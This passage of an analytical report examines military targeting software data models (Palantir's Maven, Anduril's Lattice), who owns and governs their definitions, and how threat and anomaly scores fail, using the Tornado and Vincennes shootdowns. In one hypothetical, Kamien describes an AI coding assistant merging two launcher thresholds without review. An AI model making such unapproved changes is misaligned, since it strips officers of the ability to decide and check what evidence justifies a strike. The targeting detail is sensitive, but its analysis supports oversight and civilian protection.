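In Palantir's model, each targetable entity can have one target type, which links to priorities, guidance on how to attack and standards that intelligence must meet before an attack. According to Palantir's *Target Selection Standard*, those standards cover the location error in metres, the age of the intelligence in seconds and whether the target can move. They are used to check whether a weapon would hit the right spot, but not whether the attack would be lawful. The sample data in Palantir's *Create a HighPriorityTargetList* gives the type "Airplane"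 top priority, an F-16C to neutralise it and a time limit of five minutes. These values are invented, but they show how one entry could set a commander's options and deadline.

Palantir has also used the word "target" in more than one way. Palantir's *Target* defines a target as a task, meaning an attempt to affect some entity. An apparently older Palantir document, also titled *Target*, describes a target as a record with a location and a type. The task definition fits the law better, because a building can be a target in one operation without "target" becoming part of the building's description.

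In Palantir's Target Workbench, staff move target nominations across a board. According to Palantir's *Create Target*, a new entry needs only a name, a board, a column and security settings. The location, target type and reasoning behind a detection are optional. The software rejects an invalid symbol code, but none of the documented errors concerns civilians or a missing legal review. The default columns run from "identified target" to "complete", with none for rejected nominations. Palantir's *API Reference* lists an action for deleting a target, but an analyst who later considers the same target won't see the deleted entry.

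Customers can change much of this. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a sales brochure, describes columns customers can rename, approvals they can require for sensitive targets, a log of changes, and connections to no-strike lists of places that forces should not attack. A buyer therefore has to check the configuration her own forces use, because it may include much more information than the minimum record.

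The reasoning field is useful if people fill it in. Palantir's sample gives "unusual heat signatures" as the reason for a detection, and a reviewer could point out that a clinic's generator also gives off heat. Palantir's *Create a Target*, written for an earlier version of the software, has a sample entry named "Enemy Building" with the description "Known enemy building." The text is only a placeholder, but a hurried analyst could write the same thing, leaving a reviewer nothing to check.

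### Anduril's Lattice

Lattice is a rival platform from the US defence company Anduril. Anduril suggests grouping Lattice's records into tracks, assets and geographical areas. It defines a track as any contact that friendly forces don't directly control, so a fighter jet and a shepherd would both be tracks.

Anduril's Lattice uses a field called "disposition" for standard identity. *Publish entities to Lattice* explains that the friendly asset following a track usually assesses the track's disposition, and may change it from suspicious to hostile as more information comes in. Anduril's sample record for a person or animal starts at "assumed friendly". *Get entity* lists a separate optional field for priority, which can mark something as a threat or a high-value target. Separate fields make it possible to record an enemy supply clerk as hostile without marking him as a threat. Lattice can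 also store where an override came from, so a reviewer may be able to tell whether someone changed a value by hand.

Anduril's *Create a new task and schedule it for delivery* represents uncertainty about a position in Lattice with an ellipse on the map and the probability that the object lies inside it. Lattice can also distinguish a missing value from a real zero for altitude above a reference surface. But for the number of objects in a group, zero means that nobody has entered a number, so a user can't record that she counted and found none. If a data model recorded the number of civilians in a building that way, it could not distinguish a building with no civilians from one that nobody had checked.

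### Four ways to lose the clinic

An analyst now has to enter the four-storey building, and the first problem is its function. If the menu allows only one value, she must choose between "clinic" and "command post". If she chooses "command post", a planner who later searches for medical sites won't find the building, and if she chooses "clinic", someone searching for the armed group won't find it. A free text field lets her write "clinic and command post", but the sample filter in Palantir's documentation finds only exact matches, so a search for "clinic" would still miss it. A better data model would give each use its own linked record, with the floor, the hours and the source.

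Suppose next that the data model has an optional field for protected status and contains 1,000 buildings. Analysts have marked 50 as protected, checked 200 others and found no special protection, and never looked at the remaining 750. If they fill in the field only for the protected buildings, the other 950 look the same on the screen, although analysts have checked only 200 of them. The field needs separate values for "not assessed" and "assessed, no special protection", and probably one for "disputed".

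If the field is compulsory, the choice of default still matters. With a default of "not protected", importing 1,000 buildings would record all of them as unprotected before anyone had assessed them. "Presumed civilian until assessed" would be closer to the legal rule on doubt, but it would cover most of the map with warnings, which users might learn to ignore. With either default, the record should show whether a person chose the value or the software filled it in.

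The last problem is missing records. Palantir handles protected places through separate lists, and its *Collateral Concerns* presents checking them as a deliberate step before anyone approves an operation. In its *Collateral Concern Candidate*, linking a place to these lists is optional, and in its *Collateral Concern List*, a list need not have any places linked to it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the software searches within a set distance of the proposed target, using whichever data the customer selects. These data always include the US military's global No Strike List of certain civilian facilities, which can be out of date.

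Suppose the clinic opened last month and is not on the list, so the search finds nothing. If the screen then shows "no collateral concerns", a commander could reasonably conclude that no civilians are there. Even an up-to-date list might not show the families, because it records facilities rather than people. The message "No listed site within 200 metres in the two data sets searched" would be accurate, and she would know from it that somebody still has to look at the building.

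### How much formal logic would help

BFO and OWL could prevent some of these errors. Morosoff and colleagues count roles and functions among a thing's attributes, so the building could have both a medical and a military role at once. OWL also treats a missing fact as unknown, whereas an ordinary database search often treats it as false. A program using OWL would not conclude that the building had no residents just because nobody had recorded any.

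A shared ontology should also reduce translation errors. Winters and Tolk (2009), in *C2 Domain Ontology within Our Lifetime*, describe how the Pentagon asked separate communities to organise their own data, and how those communities ended up representing the same things in several ways. If ten systems each use their own model, engineers have to translate between 45 pairs, but with one shared model they need only ten translations, which leaves fewer places to mistranslate "suspect" as "hostile". A shared ontology also makes changes easier to follow. Morosoff and colleagues show that if someone revises the definition of "base defense", a program can list every other definition that depends on it.

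However, a consistency check will pass a false entry if it contradicts nothing else in the model, as could happen if an analyst wrongly enters the clinic as a command post. Passing the check may even make the error look more trustworthy. OWL also has no built-in way to record that the building is probably a command post. Engineers can add a confidence value, but they have to decide what a value such as 0.7 means and make sure other systems don't discard it.

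The harder difficulty is philosophical. Winters and Tolk note that some ontologists, including Smith, want an ontology to represent reality rather than people's concepts of it. That works well for artillery vehicles but less well for military objectives, because whether something is a military objective depends partly on the attacker's plans, as with the bridge. Formal logic is therefore most useful for describing the building and the evidence about it, and for keeping both separate from the legal adviser's conclusion.

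### Signs that the model has dropped something

A reviewer can find many of these losses without reading any code. She needs the written definition, the list of fields and permitted values, and permission to enter a hard case such as the four-storey building. These are reasons to worry:

- The definition depends on time, as with "for such time as", but the record has no place for when a use began or ended.
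- One field combines questions that the law or doctrine keeps apart, such as whether someone is hostile, whether he is a threat and whether anyone may attack him.
- She can't enter two uses for one building.
- "No", "unknown" and "nobody has checked" all appear as the same blank or the same zero.
- The model measures doubt about where an object is but not about what it is. Palantir does include a confidence level in Palantir's *Collateral Damage Assessment*, but that record describes harm after an attack.
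- The software rejects a badly formed code but accepts a nomination without any evidence.
- Users can move an entry towards a strike, but can't mark it as rejected and say why.
- Analysts keep typing the same kind of warning into the notes. They probably need a field that the model doesn't have, and other systems may not pass the notes on.

She should also send the finished record to another system her forces use and bring it back. If the original record describes a building with a clinic, two floors of flats and a radio room, and the returned record shows a red diamond labelled "command post", she knows which parts of the definition to ask about.

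## Deciding who owns the data model and who may change it

The reviewer who finds that the data model allows only one use for the four-storey building needs somebody to change the model. An analyst with the right permissions might add a second field that afternoon, or the army might have to send the software company a request, amend a contract and wait for months. This depends partly on who holds the legal rights to the model and partly on who has the access and skill to edit it. An army can own a list of categories that only a contractor's engineers know how to change, or make daily edits to a model that somebody else owns.

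### Kamien's argument

Kamien argues that the US military has let its suppliers take control of the definitions. His company might gain work if the Pentagon started buying definitions separately from platforms, which is a reason to check his factual claims.

On his account, the Pentagon signed a series of contracts that each looked harmless, and the suppliers kept ownership of the definitions of words such as "threat", "readiness" and "escalation". Software engineers, often without operational or regional expertise, then adjust the categories to suit the application and aren't accountable for how well the result fits doctrine. Once the platform flags something as a threat, officers repeat the word in briefings, and the engineers' choice becomes doctrine in practice. An analyst who disagrees with the system's output can't show her commander which assumptions are wrong, because the definitions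 are proprietary.

He also thinks a military that buys a finished ontology loses a chance to learn. When operators, intelligence officers and doctrine specialists build their own, they argue about whether "pre-crisis signaling" is a separate category, and in doing so work out what they mean by it.

US law already requires major defence acquisition programmes to use a "modular open systems approach". Suppliers must build systems from separable parts with open, published interfaces, so that the government can replace one part without replacing everything. Kamien calls this a genuine advance, but says it covers how systems exchange data, not what the data means. Suppose one system uses "hostile" for anything that belongs to the enemy, and another uses it for anything a commander has approved for attack. The two could exchange the label without an error, but an enemy supply clerk marked hostile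 in the first would appear in the second as an approved target.

Kamien also worries about AI coding tools. An assistant tidying a program may rename categories or merge thresholds for consistency, without recognising that they carry doctrinal meaning. For example, engineers might have set the threshold for "launcher" at 0.70 in open desert and 0.80 near trees, where the model makes more mistakes. An assistant might treat the two thresholds as redundant and keep only the 0.70. The truck by the tree line, which scored 0.72, would then get a yellow box, although no officer had decided to accept weaker evidence. Kamien fears that many such small changes would alter the categories faster than any board could review them.

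He offers four questions for finding out whether an organisation owns its "map" of definitions and data:

1. Does the map match the organisation's shared understanding of its field?
2. Does the data follow the ontology faithfully?
3. Can the organisation detect in real time when events no longer fit the map?
4. Can it change the map at will?

He says the organisation doesn't own its map if the answer to any of these questions is no. This test is useful for judging control but poor for judging ownership, because none of the questions concerns legal rights. A government that wrote its own ontology but filled it with careless data would fail the second question. The fourth question also conflicts with his wish for careful review, because a commander who could change a definition at will could do so during an operation to make a doubtful target fit.

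Kamien proposes a Joint Ontology Board of operators, intelligence officers, system engineers and outside scholars who study crises and escalation. The board could inspect suppliers' ontologies, approve definitions and thresholds, and require a log of every change so that it could be reversed. Each term would have to help answer a question a commander needs answered, such as whether a unit can deploy within 72 hours. Programmes often already have change-control boards, but Kamien says these usually cover a single platform. If three programmes define "readiness" in three ways, none of their boards is responsible for resolving the difference.

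Kamien's list of members includes no lawyers, a strange omission for a body that would decide what counts as a threat. The board could also be slow. The 18th Airborne Corps improved its software in 90-day cycles, which would probably lengthen if a joint board had to approve every threshold. Kamien also wants all AI output to pass through the official ontology before a person sees it. If that ontology had no type for a water tanker, the filter might hide the cases that would have shown the gap.

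### What he documents and what he asserts

Kamien asserts his claim about ownership without naming a contract or quoting a clause, but the Pentagon's procurement rules make it plausible for part of the data model. The government normally gets unlimited rights to use, change and share non-commercial software if it paid for all the development, and much narrower rights if the developer paid. Commercial software usually comes with the same licence the seller offers everyone else. Palantir sells its platform as a commercial product, and in 2016 it won a lawsuit that forced the US Army to consider commercial products before commissioning its own.

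Palantir therefore probably owns its code and its standard record types, such as the "targetable entity". It is less clear who owns a record type that an Army unit adds to its own copy of the software, because that depends on how the contract treats a customer's configuration. A legal adviser who wants to settle the matter should look for the clause on configuration, and for one that specifies the form in which the customer can take its data model when the contract ends.

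Suppliers control only some of the definitions. The Pentagon and NATO defined "suspect" and "hostile" for military displays, and Palantir's software uses the standard symbol codes. Palantir also publishes many of its shared record types, so an analyst could show her commander that the *Facility* interface has no field for protected status. She would have more trouble showing a flaw in a threshold or a scoring rule, because the company doesn't publish those.

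Kamien writes that AI coding tools are "already" modifying definitions, but he gives no example. According to CSIS, neither the government nor its suppliers have said publicly whether AI agents edit the Maven Smart System's code. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding, which suggests that officials were at least considering their use. Such tools could accidentally change a military category wherever engineers use them, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

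He says from his own experience that most senior leaders assume the platform's categories match published doctrine. An inexpensive survey could test this by asking commanders to say who wrote the categories on their screens.

### Who sets the categories in practice

Palantir says its customers decide. In a 2026 interview, the BBC asked Louis Mosley, who heads the company in the UK and Europe, about commanders under time pressure who might have their officers rubber-stamp Maven's output (the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished the interview). He replied that military customers set the policy on who may make which decision, and added, "That's not our role." Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes in May that the military chooses how far to automate targeting, within legal bounds.

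Mosley and Kamien could both be right, because they are talking about different choices. A general can decide that only a colonel may approve a strike on a command post, while an engineer decides which properties a command post has in the software. Mosley's answer covers only the general's decision.

BBC Science Focus' *'Our product is used, on occassion, to kill people'* reports a better argument for the company. Palantir's UK head of AI says each client gets a separate copy of the software, which he compares to Excel. Clients do fill in and reshape their own copies, as they would a spreadsheet. But a blank spreadsheet has no predefined record types, whereas Palantir's defence software comes with them for targets, facilities and units. A customer in a hurry will probably keep most of them.

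The government also commissions parts of the data model. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Issues Inaugural Industry Challenge to Develop Data Ontology for Enterprise Workflows* reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) invited companies to develop an ontology for global logistics data in Maven. In a draft paper, the CDAO (2024) planned to circulate a controlled vocabulary (an approved list of terms with fixed meanings), test it with early adopters and then issue formal guidance. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Data Stewardship Roles and Responsibilities (Fiscal Year 2025)* (2026), a blog's copy of an April 2025 memo, the Army officials responsible for a field of data establish any common reference model or lexicon that the field requires. Kamien accepts that the military already reviews its doctrinal definitions and intelligence databases in a structured way, but complains that it hasn't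 extended this review to the command platforms. The documents don't disprove his complaint, because they don't show that anyone applied such processes to Maven's categories for threats and targets.

Ordinary users can add classifications too. CSIS describes Maven Logic, which lets people build and release functions based on large language models without writing code. A staff officer could presumably use it to sort reports into "urgent" and "routine" by her own rule, and her colleagues might rely on the result without knowing who wrote the rule.

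An online training document attributed to the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), a group within US Army Europe and Africa, gives rules for keeping records consistent across systems. One system should issue the identity numbers for each type of thing, other systems should use those numbers instead of making their own, and every merger, split or override should be audited. The document is marked as an unofficial draft and sits on a non-government site, so it is weak evidence of what the Army does. The rules are still sensible, because without them two systems could give the four-storey building two numbers, and an analyst who corrected one record would leave the other unchanged.

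So the categories in Maven probably come from Palantir, other companies, Pentagon offices and the users themselves. Kamien's point about "readiness" applies more strongly here than his point about property, because even if the government owned every definition, somebody would still have to check that the definitions are consistent with one another.

### Section 1504 and the working group

Congress addressed this in Section 1504 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The section establishes a Pentagon-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group. Its purpose is to "expand data interoperability, enhance information sharing, and enable more effective decision making", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The group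 could meet these goals with definitions that Palantir owns, provided every system used them.

Kamien says the new structure sits under the chief data officer and will set baseline standards. In March 2026 he judged it was still at an early stage and didn't yet cover the command platforms that need it most. The Pentagon merged its chief data officer's staff into the CDAO in 2022. If that arrangement still holds, the office that would enforce the definitions also runs Maven, and it might be reluctant to delay its own product over a disputed category.

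A member of Congress who wants to know whether Section 1504 matters for targeting could ask who sits on the group, whether any of them are lawyers, and when they must report. The most important question is whether the group can order a programme to change a definition or only recommend a change. Congress used a stronger tool in Section 1509, which limits spending on the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors and commanders. The limit applies until the defence secretary supplies a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. Maven is a core part of that plan.

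### Maven as a programme of record

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. According to CSIS, he gave officials 30 days to move its oversight to the CDAO and told Michael to consider housing it permanently in a possible new office for connected command and control. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

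The new status should help with accountability, because Congress can track the spending and summon the responsible official. But it doesn't transfer any rights in the data model. It also weakens the Pentagon's bargaining position, since a supplier has less reason to give up rights once its customer has announced a long-term commitment. Whether the open-systems rules apply in full remains unsettled, because they are mandatory for "major defence acquisition programmes", a narrower legal category than a programme of record.

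The CDAO, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary, now sits under the chief technology officer. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared the move would bury the CDAO's work, while Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said it let the office move faster and concentrate on delivering capabilities. An office with that priority may find it hard to justify spending months debating what "threat" means.

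### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A supplier can also limit a military through its terms of use, without changing any category in the data model. The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025, under terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that, during a renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove those restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that requires other suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months.

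The Pentagon argues that the law and the chain of command already govern what the military may do, and that a private company shouldn't add further limits. Anthropic argues that current models aren't reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, and that surveillance law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, Mathews (2026) reports Karp's view that the Pentagon's terms concerned non-Americans in war, not domestic use. Karp had an interest in keeping the Pentagon content, but if he is right, the fight over surveillance was more about principle than about anything the Pentagon planned to do.

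Anthropic challenged the supply chain designation in court, with mixed results by early June 2026.

The Pentagon could see Anthropic's restrictions in the contract and object to them, but it could easily miss a change in the meaning of "suspect", because an engineer can edit a definition without anyone signing anything. Losing a model is a more sudden problem. Michael admitted that the department had relied on a single AI supplier and that connecting others to classified systems took a lot of work. He said the department would never again depend on one model. The Pentagon has since made agreements with several model companies, but it still relies mainly on Palantir for the Maven platform, which contains the categories.

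### NATO as a buyer

NATO signed a deal to buy Maven in April 2025, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. The alliance's members would have to agree on the data model's definitions before they could jointly control them. Germany and the United States both objected to NATO's wording on "dual use", for different reasons. If NATO's version of Maven has a "dual use" field, an American and a German officer might fill it in differently for the same hospital.

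Separate copies let NATO keep definitions that differ from the Pentagon's. When the two exchange records, someone has to translate between those definitions, but users may assume that no translation is necessary because the copies share a brand name.

### Choices for a buyer

| Choice | What the buyer gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the supplier's definitions | A working system quickly, with upkeep included | Changes depend on the supplier, and the buyer may lose the categories if it leaves |
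| Use the supplier's platform but claim rights over certain categories | Notice of changes, a veto over the important ones and a copy to take away | A higher price, slower updates and staff who can judge a proposed change |
| Write the ontology and make suppliers build on it | Definitions that survive a change of supplier | Years of work, which may never be finished, and extra work for every supplier |
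| Commission a national platform | Less exposure to a foreign company's terms | Probably the most money and the longest wait |
| Run a second system with different definitions | A chance to notice what the main system misses | Two sets of licences and training, and arguments over which system to believe |

Kamien prefers to keep definitions, data and applications in separate layers, so that the buyer can change its tools and keep its concepts. He cites the Joint Doctrine Ontology as proof that this works, but it is weak evidence because the project was still unfinished when its developers described it. Commissioning a platform from domestic companies doesn't guarantee that the buyer will own the definitions. France commissioned its Artemis data platform from French companies, but a French company can hold definitions as property just as an American one can.

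Most buyers would probably get the best value by claiming rights over a short list of categories and letting the supplier change everything else. The list might cover protected status, standard identity, the conditions for nominating a target, and any threshold that determines what appears on a commander's screen. US law on intelligence agencies may offer a model for the contract. Section 6602 of the 2026 act directs the agencies' technology chiefs to adopt policies and contract terms for shared AI systems, and ARI, an American advocacy group, reads it as protecting the government's control of its data. Control of data is not enough by itself, so the contract should also mention definitions explicitly.

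Legislators can also ban some contract terms. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Section 1654 of the same act bans subscription models in missile defence because of fears that contractors could lock critical capabilities behind them. The ban protects the buyer from losing access, but some companies may not bid because of it.

The buyer also needs a routine for changes. The National Academies' *Data Ontologies for Data-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), a general guide, recommends a central repository, an agreed procedure for updates, version control, and a record of each change that goes out to users. It also recommends testing an ontology before release. A military buyer could include the truck and the four-storey building among its test cases. If an assistant merged the two launcher thresholds, the truck would get a yellow box in the test, and an engineer would have to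 explain why before the change reached a headquarters. The buyer has to pay someone on its staff to write those cases and interpret the results for as long as the system is in use.

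## Scoring threats and anomalies by rule and baseline

A test case can show that someone has moved a threshold, but not whether the score it applies to measures anything useful. Air defence is a good field for studying that question because navies and armies have used rules to score aircraft for decades, and governments have published inquiries into some of the fatal mistakes.

### Where the weights come from

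Threat evaluation in air defence means judging how dangerous each detected aircraft is to something it might attack, such as a ship or an airfield. The judgement is based on cues, which are observable facts such as altitude, speed and whether the aircraft answers an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. In the simplest kind of rule, the computer adds up the weights assigned to the cues that are present and shows the operator, as a threat, any aircraft whose total exceeds a threshold. The score also depends on what the crew is protecting, since an aircraft flying straight at one ship may be passing well to the side of another.

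Someone has to choose the weights in a threat score. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies that derived them from US Navy air defence personnel with an average of three and a half years' experience at sea. The studies found 18 cues for judging an aircraft, although most participants used only 6 to 13. The researchers calculated each cue's weight from how often and how early participants looked at it. The six cues with the largest weights were the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an air lane, and its radar emissions. Participants also said how much particular values of a cue should change the threat rating. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a speed of 250 knots near a coast added 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots added 1.8.

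Weights calculated this way measure how much attention people give a factor, not how accurately it identifies threats. If everyone checks an aircraft's origin first, origin gets a high weight, even at an airport that airliners and fighters share, where origin does little to distinguish them.

The studies also found that people first guessed the type of aircraft, then raised the threat rating as the data departed from the values they expected for that type, rather than simply adding up the evidence. When the data conflicted with the guess, they kept the guess, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for the odd value. One surprising value among the top six cues could change a rating regardless of the overall pattern.

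Liebhaber and Feher describe an algorithm that copies this process. It checks the six main cues first and the others only if one of the six is unexpected. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the reported significance level suggests that only about ten ratings were compared. The correlation also measures only agreement with people, so the algorithm would score well even if it repeated a mistake they had all made. A second comparison, in which the algorithm rated enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones, comes closer to testing whether its ratings were right.

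The air defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted didn't want a number on the screen, because they thought it would imply a precision that a threat rating doesn't have. Liebhaber and Feher therefore recommend the words "high", "medium" and "low", beside bars that show how far each cue raised or lowered the rating. The bars are probably more useful than the words, because an operator who knows that a cue is currently unreliable can see how much of the rating depends on it.

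More recent work replaces the list of weights with a trained model, as Taşdemir and Atan (2026) do with neural networks in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*. These networks learn their weights from examples and spread them over many internal connections, so a reviewer can't read them off a list and has to test the model on cases instead.

### Two aircraft with the same score

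A simple additive rule shows a problem that more elaborate rules share. The weights below are invented, and the threshold is 0.50.

| Cue | Weight | Airliner with a failed transponder | Attacker using the air lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply to IFF | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Closing course | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outside an air lane | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Descending | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

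Both aircraft score 0.60, so the rule flags both. An engineer could raise the threshold to 0.65 to protect the airliner, but the rule would then fail to flag the attacker too. Changing the weights wouldn't help either, because the two aircraft match on all four cues, and any rule or neural network that uses only those cues must give them the same score.

Only another cue on which they differ can separate a fighter from an airliner. For example, a ship could point its missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. Fighters usually carry a receiver that warns the pilot, who may turn away, while an airliner has no such receiver and will fly on. But a determined attacker might fly on too. A published timetable could also help if the flight is on time and someone has converted the time zone correctly.

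The rule can also wrongly rank the airliner above the attacker. The attacker's score drops to 0.25 if it switches on a transponder with a civilian code, and the airliner's score rises to 0.80 if it begins its descent to the airport. An operator working down a ranked list would then reach the airliner first.

A score of 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance that the aircraft is hostile. The weights add up to 1 only because someone chose them that way. To turn the score into a probability, analysts would need to know how many past aircraft with that score were attackers, and in most airspace almost none were.

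### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's radar screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it started to descend towards its base. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on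 the known threat from Iraq.

The crew sent an IFF challenge to check the classification and got no answer, but this added little because a missing reply was already part of the evidence. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that didn't trigger a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

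The crew had about a minute to decide, and in that time the screen showed them a category with nothing to suggest that it was about to change. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which is likely to produce automation bias (relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants). The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

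US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the command's finding that the IFF failure led the system to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. In Britain, the defence minister Ivor Caplin cited both the wide criteria and the IFF failure in his report to Parliament, and said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The emphasis matters because the two causes need different repairs. The RAF's engineers could fix a faulty transponder, but only the US Army could narrow a category in its own missile system.

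The Ministry of Defence's published recommendations include testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning. British liaison officers were to follow up on whatever the United States did after its own investigation. The Patriot crew had obeyed the rules, so an overseer looking for the decision that mattered would need to find out who approved using worldwide criteria for a war in Iraq. The British summary doesn't name that person.

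There is a reasonable argument for broad criteria, because a narrow definition might have missed an unfamiliar missile that Iraq had bought secretly, and the crew could have died. The board's preference for tighter criteria assumes that intelligence about Iraq's weapons was good. But broad criteria require better checks on what they classify as a threat, and this battery's checks were poor.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

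On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. People often say that the crew erred even though the ship's combat system was correct. For example, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

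The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that account. It compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew reported.

| Cue | What the tapes recorded | What the captain heard or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | The aircraft was descending |
| Speed | A rise to about 380 knots, then level | It was still speeding up |
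| IFF reply | Only a code in a mode that airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Air lane | About three miles from the centre, well inside | Off the line that airliners normally followed |

Aegis measured the aircraft's movements correctly but did not identify it as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

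People assigned the categories. As the aircraft crossed the coast, a console operator marked it "unknown-assumed enemy", following an instruction that is redacted in the public version of the report. Then the identification supervisor saw the military IFF code and reported a possible F-14, and another operator tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left. The supervisor had pointed his IFF equipment at the airfield, and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically.

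Early press reports made a narrower claim than the one that circulates today, which is that the computer recognised an airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Probe Not Over, Reagan Says* relayed leaks that Aegis had got the aircraft's speed and altitude right, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* said that sailors had misread the radar data. Today's claim is only a small step further, but it would imply a different repair, because a crew that ignores a correct category needs training in when to trust it. The Vincennes crew had no correct category to ignore, and their displays made it hard to notice that the one they had assigned was wrong.

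The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain, William Rogers, relied on spoken reports. The air lane was 20 miles wide, but the screen showed it as a single line, slightly off the true centre. Whoever entered it that way had created a display on which an aircraft three miles from the centre could look out of place while still inside the lane. Rogers counted its position as evidence against it, because the airliners he had seen before kept to the middle.

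The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, attributed them to stress and to the operator's conviction that he was watching an F-14. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, adds in *The Fog of War* that the system's handling of track numbers was also at fault. Two ships' systems had given the airliner different numbers, and the computer kept one, 4131. It then reassigned the other, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner.

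The inquiry's timeline gives Cox's account some support. It records an operator on the Vincennes opening track 4474 for five seconds, two minutes before the missiles hit, when the aircraft on that track was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. After the attack, the ship reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't explain why several people remembered a descent. Stress and a reused track number could both have contributed.

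The invented weights from the previous example show how much wrong inputs could matter, although the ship did not use such a sum. On the recorded data, Flight 655 scores 0.25, for its closing course alone. The crew believed it was also out of its lane and descending, which raises the score to 0.65. With a threshold of 0.50, the rule would have flagged the flight based on the crew's beliefs but not on the recorded data.

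Officials disagreed about whether better information would have changed the outcome. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Crowe thought the F-14 label made little difference, since without it Rogers would still have had to treat the contact as an assumed enemy. Crowe said Rogers had every right to suspect it "until proved otherwise".

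That is a strong defence of the captain, who had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of a possible threat. But it also shows how much the initial category mattered. Once "assumed enemy" was the default, the crew needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, and an airline pilot who wasn't answering on the right frequency couldn't supply it.

Events on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, give some evidence for Fogarty's view. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard the F-14 report but judged the aircraft no threat. According to the US Department of Defense, he considered how far it would pass from his ship, its lack of radar emissions, precedent, and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His situation was easier, because the aircraft wasn't flying at him. Cox reports that Carlson had also pointed his missile radar at the aircraft and seen no reaction. Carlson did not pass on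 his assessment, because he assumed the more advanced cruiser had better information.

### Anomaly as distance from a baseline

A threat score measures how closely something resembles an attacker, while an anomaly score measures how far it departs from what is normal for that place and time. Calculating an anomaly score doesn't require a description of an attacker. Intelligence analysts call the routine movements of a person, or around a place, a "pattern of life", and software can use a record of those movements as its baseline.

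One common method divides the difference between today's value and the average by the standard deviation, which measures how much the values usually vary:

anomaly score = (observed value − average) ÷ standard deviation

If a compound receives an average of 40 vehicles a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and a drone counts 58 on the day of a religious festival, the score is (58 − 40) ÷ 5, or 3.6. A system with a threshold of 3 would flag the compound. If daily counts followed a bell curve, a day that busy would occur about once in 17 years.

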